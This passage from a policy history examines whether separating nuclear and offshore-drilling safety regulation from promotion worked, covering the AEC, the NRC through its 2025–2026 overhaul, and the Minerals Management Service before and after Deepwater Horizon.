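The dispute that most exposed the AEC's own experts began shortly before Schlesinger arrived. A large power reactor of the period held about 100 tons of uranium in thousands of thin metal rods, cooled by water flowing between them. If a big pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but the radioactive material in the rods would keep producing enough heat to melt them. An emergency system therefore had to flood the core again within about a minute.

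Engineers had designed these emergency cooling systems almost entirely from simplified computer calculations. In November and December 1970 the AEC tested emergency cooling on a small model in Idaho, and the emergency water went straight out through the same break as the original water. The computer programs had predicted otherwise, and designers were relying on such programs for real plants. The tests did not show that real systems would fail, because the model was not a realistic copy of a power reactor.

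*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* reports that in May 1971 the AEC told Congress to expect licensing delays while a task force looked into the problem. The task force proposed interim safety criteria within weeks, and the commissioners adopted them on 29 June. Every reactor that was operating or waiting for a licence could meet the criteria.

In the same month the AEC stopped paying for experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. Fuel rods there had begun to swell, buckle and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum that the new criteria allowed. Swollen rods can block the channels that carry cooling water. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC: "We are astounded at your decision to discontinue this experimental work."

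The account openly favors the critics, but the AEC's conduct can be partly defended. It had asked Congress for more money for safety research in May, and it was planning much more elaborate tests in Idaho from 1974. A serious pipe break was also unlikely at any particular plant, while each month's delay cost the utilities millions. Still, it is hard to think of a good safety reason for dropping the Oak Ridge work just as it began to produce unfavorable results.

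The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the issue. Its members knew little about reactor engineering at first. Henry Kendall, a physicist who became the group's main technical expert, later admitted he had been unsure of the basic differences between the two main kinds of commercial reactor. When he and two colleagues visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, they were surprised to find that the scientists there largely shared their doubts.

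The AEC opened public hearings on the criteria in January 1972, and they ran on and off until July 1973. There, some of the AEC's own experts repeated in public the doubts they had raised internally. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two members of the regulatory staff, had advised against the interim criteria before the commissioners adopted them. They testified that engineers could not predict the performance of the cooling systems well enough to justify licensing on that basis. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge said he also had reservations and named more than two dozen colleagues who shared them. Daniel Ford, a young economist who led much of the questioning for the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the hearings in August 1972 that he was astonished by how many insiders disagreed with the AEC's official position.

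The AEC's own experts were describing a gap between knowledge and action that points to a lack of will. The hearings did lead the AEC to tighten the criteria at the end of 1973, though by far less than the critics had wanted. Among other changes, it lowered the maximum temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

### The Energy Reorganization Act

Distrust of the AEC was growing, but the law that abolished it began as a plan for organising energy research. In 1971 President Richard Nixon proposed a large new department of natural resources, which would have taken over the AEC's research policy and funding but left the agency intact. In June 1973 he instead proposed splitting the agency. An Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would take the AEC's laboratories and development work and add research on coal, solar power and other sources.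 Licensing would go to a separate commission.

By autumn the country was in an energy crisis. On 7 November Nixon asked Congress on national television to consider the research agency separately from the larger department, so that arguments about the department would not delay it. The Senate committee's report also listed energy research as the bill's first aim, followed by a stronger nuclear regulator. It described the separation of regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose".

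Abraham Ribicoff, the Connecticut senator who steered the bill, made the argument from conflict of interest. One agency had managed the growth of the industry and regulated it too, and "it is clearly not in the public interest to continue this special relationship", as Edwin Lyman quotes him in The Hill's *Conflicts of interest surrounding nuclear laws could undermine US safety*. Ribicoff's committee added an argument about capacity. It called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished" beside the development side. The division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees, and the AEC was predicting that the country's 43 reactors would grow to 1,000 by the end of the century. (The actual number never got much above 110.)

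Supporters of nuclear power also wanted the split. Chet Holifield, who had tried in 1956 to make the AEC build six reactors itself, sponsored the House bill. Dixy Lee Ray testified for the reorganisation. The Senate committee found that witnesses from outside the government, including executives and environmentalists, generally favoured it.

The nuclear industry's supporters had practical reasons to back the split. By 1974 the AEC's approval no longer reassured many people, and each licence was likely to face a long hearing and perhaps a lawsuit. A licence from a body with no stake in the plant would be more credible. The industry would also get a development agency, ERDA, with a $10 billion, five-year research programme and no licensing work to distract it. Environmental groups worried that ERDA would favour nuclear power over everything else, since nine-tenths of its money would come from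 the AEC's programmes.

The committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. In the final law, *Public Law 93-438* (1974), the U.S. Congress found it in the public interest to separate licensing and regulation from the AEC's other work, and to ensure that both had adequate technical resources. President Gerald Ford signed it on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the NRC and ERDA opened on 19 January 1975, and that ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

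The table shows how the Senate committee expected the division to work. Its figures are plans for the 1975 budget year. The final act changed the regulator's name and some details but kept the plan's main features.

| | Regulator (NRC) | Development agency (ERDA) |
|---|---|---|
| Main functions | Licensing and inspecting civilian reactors, protecting nuclear material from theft, safety research for regulation | Developing reactors and other energy sources, enriching uranium, making and testing nuclear weapons, basic research |
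| Staff | 1,923, nearly all from the AEC's regulatory division | 5,988 permanent posts from the AEC, about 1,100 from other agencies and some 85,000 contractors' employees |
| Budget | About $125 million to operate | About $4.2 billion |
| Laboratories | Guaranteed access to ERDA's | Nearly all of the AEC's |
| Power over the other body | Licenses certain ERDA demonstration reactors and waste stores | None over licences |

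Nixon's version would mostly have renamed the AEC, leaving the regulatory division as it was and transferring the sitting commissioners without a new Senate vote. The committee required them to be confirmed again. It also replaced the Director of Regulation, through whom everything had to pass, with three directors of equal rank for reactors, nuclear material and research, and made company officers liable to penalties if they failed to report dangerous defects.

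The research office was probably the most important addition. Under Nixon's plan, the regulator would have kept relying on the developers' staff for safety research, as the AEC's regulators had. The committee wanted the regulator to have its own staff who could decide what to test, though they would still do most of the testing in ERDA's laboratories.

Only part of the planned increase in the regulator's operating budget was new money. The budget was set to more than double, from $54 million, but $53 million of the new total was for safety research that the AEC had previously managed elsewhere. The committee estimated the net extra cost of the two new agencies at about $4 million a year.

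The division was also incomplete, because ERDA continued to oversee the safety of its own weapons plants and most of its own research reactors. The act did little to increase the regulator's political independence, since AEC commissioners already had fixed terms and the law already allowed the president to dismiss them only for cause. The 1974 act is therefore close to a pure case of structural separation.

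### How much the dual mandate explains

Ignorance about reactor safety explains much of the weak regulation in the 1950s. No agency, whatever its mandate, could have known in 1956 whether a large fast breeder reactor was safe. But the commissioners could have waited for a prototype, as their most cautious advisers wanted, and they let construction start instead. Their commitment to rapid development probably influenced that choice, as Walker believes, though they might have made it anyway.

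Congress also favored promotion. It had written promotion into the law, and the loudest complaint in the 1956 House hearing was that the AEC was too slow. A separate regulator would have had to ask the same legislators for its budget. If Congress had split the agency in 1957, when enthusiasm for nuclear power was near its height, the new regulator might have been almost as accommodating as the AEC.

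The weapons programme weakened regulation mainly by taking up time and money. Walker writes that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. In the 1975 plans, the military work alone came to $1.5 billion, more than twenty times the $68 million requested for regulation under the old structure. Even without a duty to promote civilian power, an AEC that made bombs might still have treated reactor safety as a secondary concern. Biber predicts this neglect of secondary goals, which can occur without anyone being biased in favour of the industry.

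By 1971 the dual mandate looks more important, because the AEC was now partly responsible for how little it knew about reactor safety. Its advisory panel had asked for years for realistic tests of emergency cooling. But the officials who decided which safety research to fund were also developing new reactors, and they gave the tests a low priority. Even for 1975, the government planned to spend $473 million on breeder reactors, about nine times what the new regulator would have for safety research. Blaming limited knowledge rather than the mandate leaves unexplained why the AEC funded so little of this research.

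Evidence also suggests that the AEC could improve without a split. Regulation's share of its spending on civilian reactors rose from under 4% in 1969 to 14% in 1974. Schlesinger changed the agency's tone, and the hearings produced stricter cooling criteria. These changes came while the AEC still had both roles, though mostly after a lawsuit or a public embarrassment.

Separating regulation from promotion would not have fixed every problem, because safety tasks also competed with each other for attention. An internal AEC study found that the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands was "entirely inadequate", partly because the regulatory division gave it less attention than reactor safety.

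The clearest damage from the dual mandate was to the AEC's credibility. In 1973 a nuclear engineer might reasonably have thought the new cooling criteria were strict enough. But a family living near a reactor had no good way to check, and knew that the agency vouching for the criteria also wanted the reactor built.

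## How the nuclear regulator fared after the division

The NRC opened in January 1975 with no promotional task, but almost all its staff came from the AEC's regulatory division and brought their habits and unfinished cases with them. Its legal powers were much like the AEC's, and no reactor disaster had forced Congress to act. Its first years therefore come closer than most cases to showing the effect of separation alone.

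### What the Kemeny Commission found

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but President Jimmy Carter asked a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate both the accident and the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Kemeny's report, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. According to the report, one NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

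The best evidence for this is that the NRC left known problems unsolved. If a safety problem affected several plants, officials could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. They were reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences. Some inspectors struggled to get their superiors to pay attention to serious problems, and the agency rarely used its limited power to impose fines. The damaged reactor had received its operating licence 13 months before the accident with several safety issues still open, and two NRC offices shared responsibility for the reactor.

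Other failings that the Kemeny Commission listed had little to do with promotion, since officials could have made the same mistakes without caring whether the industry grew. The regulator required applicants to analyse only accidents in which a single system failed, but two had failed independently at Three Mile Island. Its staff concentrated on equipment and neglected operator training. Nobody looked systematically for warning signs in plants' reports. The five commissioners were unsure of their role, and strict rules still kept them from discussing licensing cases with key staff, as they had at the AEC.

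The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, who could bring in new people. It evidently thought that changing the agency's legal task had not changed its staff enough. The NRC kept its five commissioners, but it did become stricter. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026), a history of attempts to reform the NRC, describes how the agency stationed two inspectors at every plant, tightened its rules on training and began collecting data on how plants were running. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

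The NRC was separate from the promotion of nuclear power in both years, so separation cannot explain the increase. The accident is the obvious explanation. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* found a similar pattern among bank regulators, whose enforcement rose and fell with crises and politics. Separation may still have helped, since an agency that also had to promote reactors might have responded less firmly to the accident or relaxed sooner.

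By the 1990s people were accusing the NRC of being both too strict and too lax. A consulting firm that several utilities hired in 1994 found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for refusing these demands. In 1997 Congress's auditors faulted the agency for tolerating declining performance at some plants. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the most serious risks. In 2000 the NRC introduced a system that graded problems by their importance for safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised it.

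Domenici's threat may well have improved regulation, but it also showed how easily a politician could pressure the NRC without changing its legal mandate.

### The case that the NRC has been too cautious

When a country does not build a reactor, it usually gets the electricity from another source. In the United States this has often been coal, which kills people through air pollution. Longstreth and colleagues cite data on accidents and pollution showing that nuclear power is far safer than coal and about as safe as renewables. If the NRC's rules prevented reactors that would have replaced coal plants, they probably caused deaths, although no family could have traced one to a licensing decision. In the earlier worked example, a safety-only agency causes the same kind of hidden loss.

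Figures support the charge. The first reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second received its licence in 1987, thirteen years after its permit. Utilities have completed only three new reactors in the past 25 years, according to ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom.

Applicants also pay for the NRC's time. In 1990 Congress told the agency to recover at least 90% of its budget from the companies it serves, so a slow review is more expensive for the applicant. In 2025, developers of advanced reactors paid a discounted rate of $148 per hour of staff work, less than half the normal rate. Large utilities could absorb such fees in the 1970s, but many of today's developers are small start-ups.

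Some of the rules are also hard to defend on safety grounds. Until 2024 the NRC held an in-person hearing on every application, even if nobody opposed it. It requires plants to reduce radiation doses that are already below the legal limits, on the assumption that any dose can do harm, though it accepts that at very low doses it is generally impossible to tell whether disease increases. When builders at the Vogtle plant in Georgia needed 180 small design changes, each had to go through an amendment process, even though the NRC had licensed the plant under a reform partly meant to make construction easier.

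The NRC has recently shown that it can work faster. It completed the technical review for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. For applications to increase the output of existing reactors, early data show that each review takes 45% less effort. It is too early to know whether the faster reviews are as thorough as the old ones, but if they are, the old ones wasted a lot of time.

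### Cost, demand and finance

Some of the worst growth in licensing times came before the NRC existed, which makes it harder to blame separation for the delays. Under the AEC, the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The AEC was also promoting nuclear power at the time, so the delay did not come from having safety as its only task. Its licensing and inspection caseload had grown sixfold while its staff had grown by only half, and applicants can mistake a shortage of staff for excessive caution.

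Utilities were also ordering fewer reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, and by then had placed no new orders since 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, labour costs were rising and projects were harder to finance. The strict regulation of the 1980s cannot have caused a decline that began earlier. Regulation in the 1970s may still have contributed, because officials were already tightening the rules and applying some of them to plants under construction.

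In the 2000s the NRC prepared for a nuclear revival. Its budget grew from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and its staff from 3,100 to more than 4,000. Utilities applied to build 28 reactors. Then the recession reduced demand for electricity, shale gas became cheap, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan renewed public fear of nuclear power. Most of the reactors were never built, even though the NRC had hired staff to license them. New security rules after the September 2001 attacks had also raised costs, but cheap gas would probably have stopped many of the projects under any regulator.

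Better data could help to separate the effect of regulation from that of the market.

| Data | If regulation was the main obstacle | If cost and demand were |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled projects | Utilities gave up while waiting for permits, or after the NRC ordered changes | Utilities gave up projects that already had permits |
| Construction delays, month by month | Builders mostly waited for the NRC | Builders mostly waited for parts, workers or money |
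| The same reactor design in several countries | Cheaper and quicker where regulators require less | Similar overruns everywhere |
| Orders after the current reforms | Orders rise even where demand for electricity is flat | Orders rise only where demand or subsidies grow |

Even if regulation were the main obstacle, that alone would not show that the regulator was too cautious. That judgment also requires an estimate of how much harm the rules prevented. The good safety record since 1979 is consistent with rules that were about right and with rules that were several times stricter than necessary.

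On present evidence, the NRC was too cautious in some ways, such as holding hearings that nobody had asked for. It is much less clear that the agency was the main reason the United States built so few reactors. There is even less reason to blame the separation, because the agency became strict after an accident rather than after the split.

### Congress changes the mission

By the mid-2010s, companies were developing smaller reactors that fit poorly into rules written for large ones. For instance, requiring fences of a certain height makes little sense for an underground reactor. Both parties wanted more nuclear power, partly because it emits little carbon. Congress ordered a new licensing process in a law that took effect in 2019, and went further in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed.

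The act requires the NRC to regulate "in a manner that is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first expansion of the agency's mission beyond public health and safety. The NRC's new mission statement, from January 2025, still begins with safety but also commits the agency to "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

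This resembles a growth duty, and it is a sensible correction if officials previously gave too little weight to the benefits. The word "unnecessarily" leaves room for limits needed for safety. A regulator can stop wasting applicants' time without promoting them, but "enabling deployment" could become promotion if officials start to judge their work by the number of reactors they approve.

Much depends on how judges interpret "efficient". In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Joslin and colleagues expect courts to read the word as requiring cost-benefit analysis. The NRC might then have to give up an extra safety margin that cost more than the harm it was likely to prevent. Engineers can estimate that harm for older reactors from decades of operating data, but they have little data for the new designs. The calculation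 for those designs could look precise while depending mostly on a guess about the chance of an accident.

### The executive order of May 2025

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks. He gave the agency 18 months for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The order also required deadlines for licensing decisions, enforced by fee caps. Because the NRC is funded mostly by fees, it would presumably have to bear the cost of a review that ran late. The order also called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing, lighter oversight of existing plants and a faster licensing route for reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon had already approved.

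The administration's reasons were energy security, economic growth and American leadership in nuclear technology. ProPublica reports that Trump also wanted to quadruple nuclear output and supply data centres for the AI boom. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, claims that AI's demand for electricity accounts for some of the pressure on the regulator, and Trump's stated goals support this. But Congress was already rewriting the NRC's mandate before that demand became a national concern, so AI probably explains why the changes became urgent better than it explains the direction they took.

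In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had spoken publicly about the importance of the NRC's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The White House said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". That September, the two remaining Democrats told a Senate committee that they too might lose their jobs at any time if they opposed the president, including on safety rules.

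The White House also began reviewing the NRC's draft rules, so the agency can no longer publish early drafts for comment. Longstreth and colleagues, who support much of the reform, want that practice back because it caught mistakes before the formal proposal.

The most direct link between promotion and regulation is the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's development work. Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the department, told colleagues at a meeting in the summer of 2025, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to meeting records reviewed by ProPublica. Cohen later became the department's chief counsel for nuclear policy and sits on the committee that steers the NRC's rule changes. According to ProPublica's sources, he also handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor start-up, at the NRC's offices, and the agency's ethics officials warned him that this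 probably broke conflict-of-interest rules. Valar was suing the NRC at about that time to escape its authority. Cohen did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

The agency has meanwhile lost many staff. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026, compared with nearly 350 arrivals in the last year of the Biden administration. Losses were especially heavy in the reactor and nuclear-material safety teams and among staff with ten or more years of experience. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that "interns and fellows" would replace the most experienced employees, as FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs in 2027, although the NRC expects more than two dozen applications for new designs.

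Several of the critics want more nuclear power. Scott Morris, who worked at the NRC for more than 32 years and voted for Trump twice, supports deregulation but thinks putting political operatives in the agency's senior leadership is dangerous. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that promotes nuclear energy, wants faster approvals but also wants the NRC to regain more of its independence. ProPublica reports that other pro-nuclear groups have privately tried to explain to their contacts in the administration that an independent regulator helps keep public support.

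Companies with applications before the agency are happier. At an annual conference in 1989, a senior NRC official told the industry, "We do not trust you, you do not trust us." At the same conference in 2026, an executive of Radiant, another reactor start-up, said that working with the NRC "feels like a partnership". This may mean officials now answer questions promptly, which would be an improvement, but a company might also say the same about a regulator that had become too friendly.

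### The Supreme Court and the removal of commissioners

When Trump dismissed Hanson, federal law required a president to have a good reason to remove an NRC commissioner. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the same kind of protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired two of its members because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six of the nine justices held that he could, reasoning that the FTC exercises executive power and the president must therefore be able to remove its members at will.

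The democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so a commissioner whom the president cannot remove is not accountable to anyone they elected. Someone who thinks the NRC has needlessly kept the country on coal could reasonably want an elected leader to be able to change it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that Congress had deliberately kept areas such as nuclear energy at a distance from party politics. She expected dozens of commissions, including the NRC, to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

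The case did not concern the NRC directly. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School pointed out to Clark and colleagues that the ruling does not explicitly end the protection at another energy regulator, and the same is presumably true of the NRC. But the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the decision "almost certainly" invalidates the protections at other independent agencies. The Court expressly left open whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve and certain specialised courts. In July the White House cited the ruling when it fired members of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission (Erickson and Banco 2026, *Trump fires Election Assistance Commission members ahead of midterms*). The Court later declined to review the dismissal of a member of the National Labor Relations Board (The New Republic, *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*). An NRC commissioner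 who voted against the White House at the end of 2026 would have little reason to expect help from the courts.

Before the ruling, Joslin and colleagues argued that safety depends less on this kind of independence than people claim. The Environmental Protection Agency has always answered to the president and has saved many lives, while the more independent Consumer Product Safety Commission has sometimes failed. But Longstreth and colleagues note that the way the environmental agency works changes radically with the party in the White House. Such changes would be awkward for nuclear power even without an accident, because a reactor takes years to build and decades to repay its investors.

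### The rules at the end of 2026

When the order's 18 months ended on 23 November 2026, some of the new rules were final and others were still in progress. In July, the NRC had proposed its main overhaul of licensing, oversight and siting, along with a less open-ended approach to low doses of radiation.

On 22 October the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use test data from reactors at Energy Department and Pentagon sites (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). About a dozen companies plan to take part in the Energy Department's programme, which gives each company a team of officials to help it through the bureaucracy. According to ProPublica, the department also rewrote its own safety rules for these reactors and showed them to the companies before making them public.

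The NRC has good reason to use good data from a working reactor. FedScoop reports that the agency promises to review each application independently and, after objections, added a clause stating that its safety standards remain the same. Still, the data will come from a programme whose managers want the reactors to succeed, and the NRC will have fewer experienced people to check it. AEC regulators had a similar problem when they relied on the developers for safety research.

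Two more rules followed in November. The first sets strict deadlines for hearings on contested licences, with an 18-month schedule for most of the complex cases. The NRC dropped its plan to limit the role of non-lawyer representatives, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The second narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that warned about the Fermi reactor in 1956. The committee would keep reviewing new designs but would no longer routinely examine licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). That rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

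There is a case for the change to the panel. The panel's chairman supports it, and reformers had long complained that reviewing familiar reactors took time its members could have spent on new ones. But the panel will also lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, and it is hard to see how that would speed up licensing.

### How long the separation lasted

The 1974 separation still exists formally. The NRC has its own commissioners and no budget for promotion, whereas the government merged its offshore drilling agencies again in 2026. Almost fifty years after the separation, Congress told the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its risks. About a year later, an official from the department that promotes nuclear power gained a large say over the NRC's rules.

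The arrangement was probably less robust than its fifty-year history suggests. For much of that time few companies wanted to build reactors, so politicians had little to gain from pushing the regulator to approve them. The exception was the revival of the 2000s, when Congress wanted new reactors and gave the NRC more money and staff, and the separation survived intact. It fared much worse after 2024, when a president who wanted reactors quickly was also willing to fire a commissioner.

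At the NRC, separation from promotion seems to have depended on political independence. Congress could forbid the agency to promote nuclear power, but the ban was much less effective once commissioners could lose their jobs for resisting a president who was promoting it. The ADVANCE Act alone might have produced a faster regulator that still made its own decisions. Under the same act, a later president could remove the Energy Department's lawyer from the steering committee within a day, but training replacements for some of the staff who have left would take at least a decade.

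## Offshore drilling, aviation and Japanese nuclear power

Unlike Congress in 1974, governments have sometimes separated promotion from safety regulation only after people died. The United States did so in aviation in 1996, after an airliner crashed in Florida, and in offshore drilling from 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Japan did so in 2012, after the meltdowns at Fukushima. The drilling case is especially useful because the American government has since reversed most of the reform.

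### The Minerals Management Service

The Department of the Interior set up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, regulate the safety of their drilling and collect the money they owed the government. Leasing was the promotional task. Federal law called for the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and gas, and MMS had to pursue this while protecting workers and the sea.

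On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped from the well. On 19 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split the Minerals Management Service (MMS) into three. Three days later, President Barack Obama created a commission to investigate the disaster. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by the American environmental group NRDC, attributes the split to the commission's recommendation, but Salazar had announced it before the commission existed.

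In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also blamed the government. It found that the different duties of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had led to a "confusion of goals", and that demand for lease revenue and pressure from the industry had often pushed the service to put development ahead of safety. MMS had also been short of money, staff and technical knowledge.

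The pressure helped keep MMS from issuing two rules. In 1991 the service began talking with the industry about whether to require every company to have a formal system for managing safety risks. It tried to impose this requirement under several administrations, but the industry objected, and the requirement came only in September 2010. MMS also proposed that companies report more data on their accidents, but gave up after the White House budget office agreed with the industry's complaints about the cost. The American offshore industry had the highest reported death rate among its international peers but the lowest reported injury rate, so companies probably left many injuries unreported.

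These two examples do not fit the commission's diagnosis neatly. In both, MMS wanted the stricter rule but gave in to outside pressure. A safety agency with no leasing role would have faced the same companies and budget office, although it might have resisted more strongly.

Interior moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The commission considered this plan a significant improvement but thought safety officials would still feel pressure to increase production. ENR reported that the commission's first recommendation was a new safety agency inside the department, completely separate from the leasing division. Congress never created one, so the separation rested on a secretary's order, which a later secretary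 could replace without legislation.

### Carrigan's explanation

Carrigan used MMS's budgets, staffing records and appearances before Congress to dispute the usual account of its failure. Critics had said that safety conflicted with both revenue and leasing, and he examined the two conflicts separately.

He found that MMS had already kept revenue collection separate from offshore oversight. In September 2008, 56% of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana, where 69% of its engineers and investigators worked. The two groups' computer systems were not fully linked. When a company corrected its production figures, the offshore staff did not tell the revenue staff, who might not discover the error for years. It therefore seems unlikely that inspectors were lenient with drillers to help colleagues with whom they barely shared data.

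Carrigan adds that if MMS had sacrificed safety for revenue, revenue collection should have gone well, but it drew more criticism than any other part of the agency. Between 1986 and 2009, Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue and seven mainly about offshore operations. Congress responded by giving the revenue side more money, while the offshore side's budget fell by 38% after inflation in the 15 years to 1997. The two sides seem to have competed for funding more than they worked together to increase oil production.

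The service's best-known scandals do not show a conflict between revenue and safety either. Government investigators found in 2008 that employees in a programme that sold the government's share of the oil had accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies, but these employees did not regulate drilling. Staff at an office that oversaw drilling, in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had also accepted hunting trips and sports tickets until at least 2007. One of them explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. A separate safety agency that hired from those towns would have had the same problem.

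MMS did not separate leasing from safety in this way. Interior had deliberately put them in one division because two earlier agencies had coordinated the work badly. Carrigan's point that MMS had already separated its tasks therefore applies only to revenue. For leasing and safety, he argues instead that politicians and the public decided which task came first. Their priorities changed in the mid-1990s.

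| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearings in which MMS staff discussed offshore regulation | 21 (1982–1993) | 2 (1994–2009) |
| Average yearly change in the safety programme's budget, after inflation | −2.1% (1983–1996) | +2.3% (1996–2009) |
| Average yearly change in the leasing and environmental programme's budget | −5.8% (1983–1996) | +3.7% (1996–2009) |
| Monthly increase in the average water depth of Gulf oil production | Under 4 feet (five years before a 1995 law on deep-water drilling) | Almost 18 feet (five years after it) |
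| Americans who put the environment before economic growth, for each one who put growth first | Almost 4 (1991) | Slightly under 1 (early 2010) |

In the earlier period, President George H.W. Bush banned drilling off much of the coast after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 frightened the country. In the later period, Congress excused companies from some payments if they drilled in deep water, and in 2006 it gave MMS a year to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "today generally don't cause spills". MMS combined leasing and safety throughout both periods, so its structure cannot explain the change.

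The figures on hearings are the most striking evidence of neglect. The budgets are weaker evidence, because the safety programme's budget still grew in the later period, though more slowly than the others. Carrigan also notes that MMS had reasons to work closely with the big oil companies in deep water. Neither MMS nor the companies yet knew how to drill there safely, and MMS wanted its inspectors to concentrate on small, inexperienced firms. This was a defensible use of a shrinking staff. A reviewer for the Cato Institute notes that politicians generally praised MMS until the disaster.

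Carrigan has good evidence of what politicians wanted, but it cannot show how a separate safety bureau would have responded to them. He suspects that such a bureau would have behaved much the same, and that critics would have called it a rogue agency if it had resisted. He may be right, but a separate bureau would have had to give way to somebody outside it, whereas MMS's managers could settle the matter among themselves. Some of the service's scientists told reporters that managers "routinely" overruled them when they warned of environmental risks. The 2011 division did little for those scientists because it left environmental review in the leasing bureau.

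### The Marine Minerals Administration

In April 2026, the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. People who had investigated offshore regulation after the 2010 spill warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight, according to Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals* reports that the industry's first reactions were mostly favourable.

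*Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Department of the Interior's order, justifies the merger on the grounds that two bureaus meant two sets of executives, computer systems and support staff for overlapping work, and that officials spent too much effort on coordination. Carrigan predicted such coordination problems in 2012 and may have been right, but the order does not estimate the cost of the duplication or give an example of a decision that was worse because of it.

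The department's account of the disaster is only partly right. According to the order, reviews found that the root causes were mainly company failures, "not organizational deficiencies" within MMS. The commission blamed the companies for the blowout, but it also concluded that mixed duties had weakened MMS, and it wanted those duties separated further than Salazar had planned.

The order keeps the revenue office independent to avoid conflicts of interest. If Carrigan is right, this separation mattered least for safety, because revenue collection and safety regulation barely affected each other. The merger reunites leasing and safety regulation, which could conflict on any given well. Carrigan's argument about coordination supports the merger, since leasing and safety staff need the same knowledge of the same wells, but his argument about politics suggests that the timing is bad. *Trump Administration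 Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Congress has ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska. The order also lists "energy dominance" among the priorities the merger should serve.

The two bureaus have also shrunk, from 1,500 full-time staff under the Biden administration to about 1,000 this year, according to Saving Seafood (2026). The new agency will have the added job of overseeing the country's first offshore mining. The department still carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, but it is harder to tell from that count how thorough they were.

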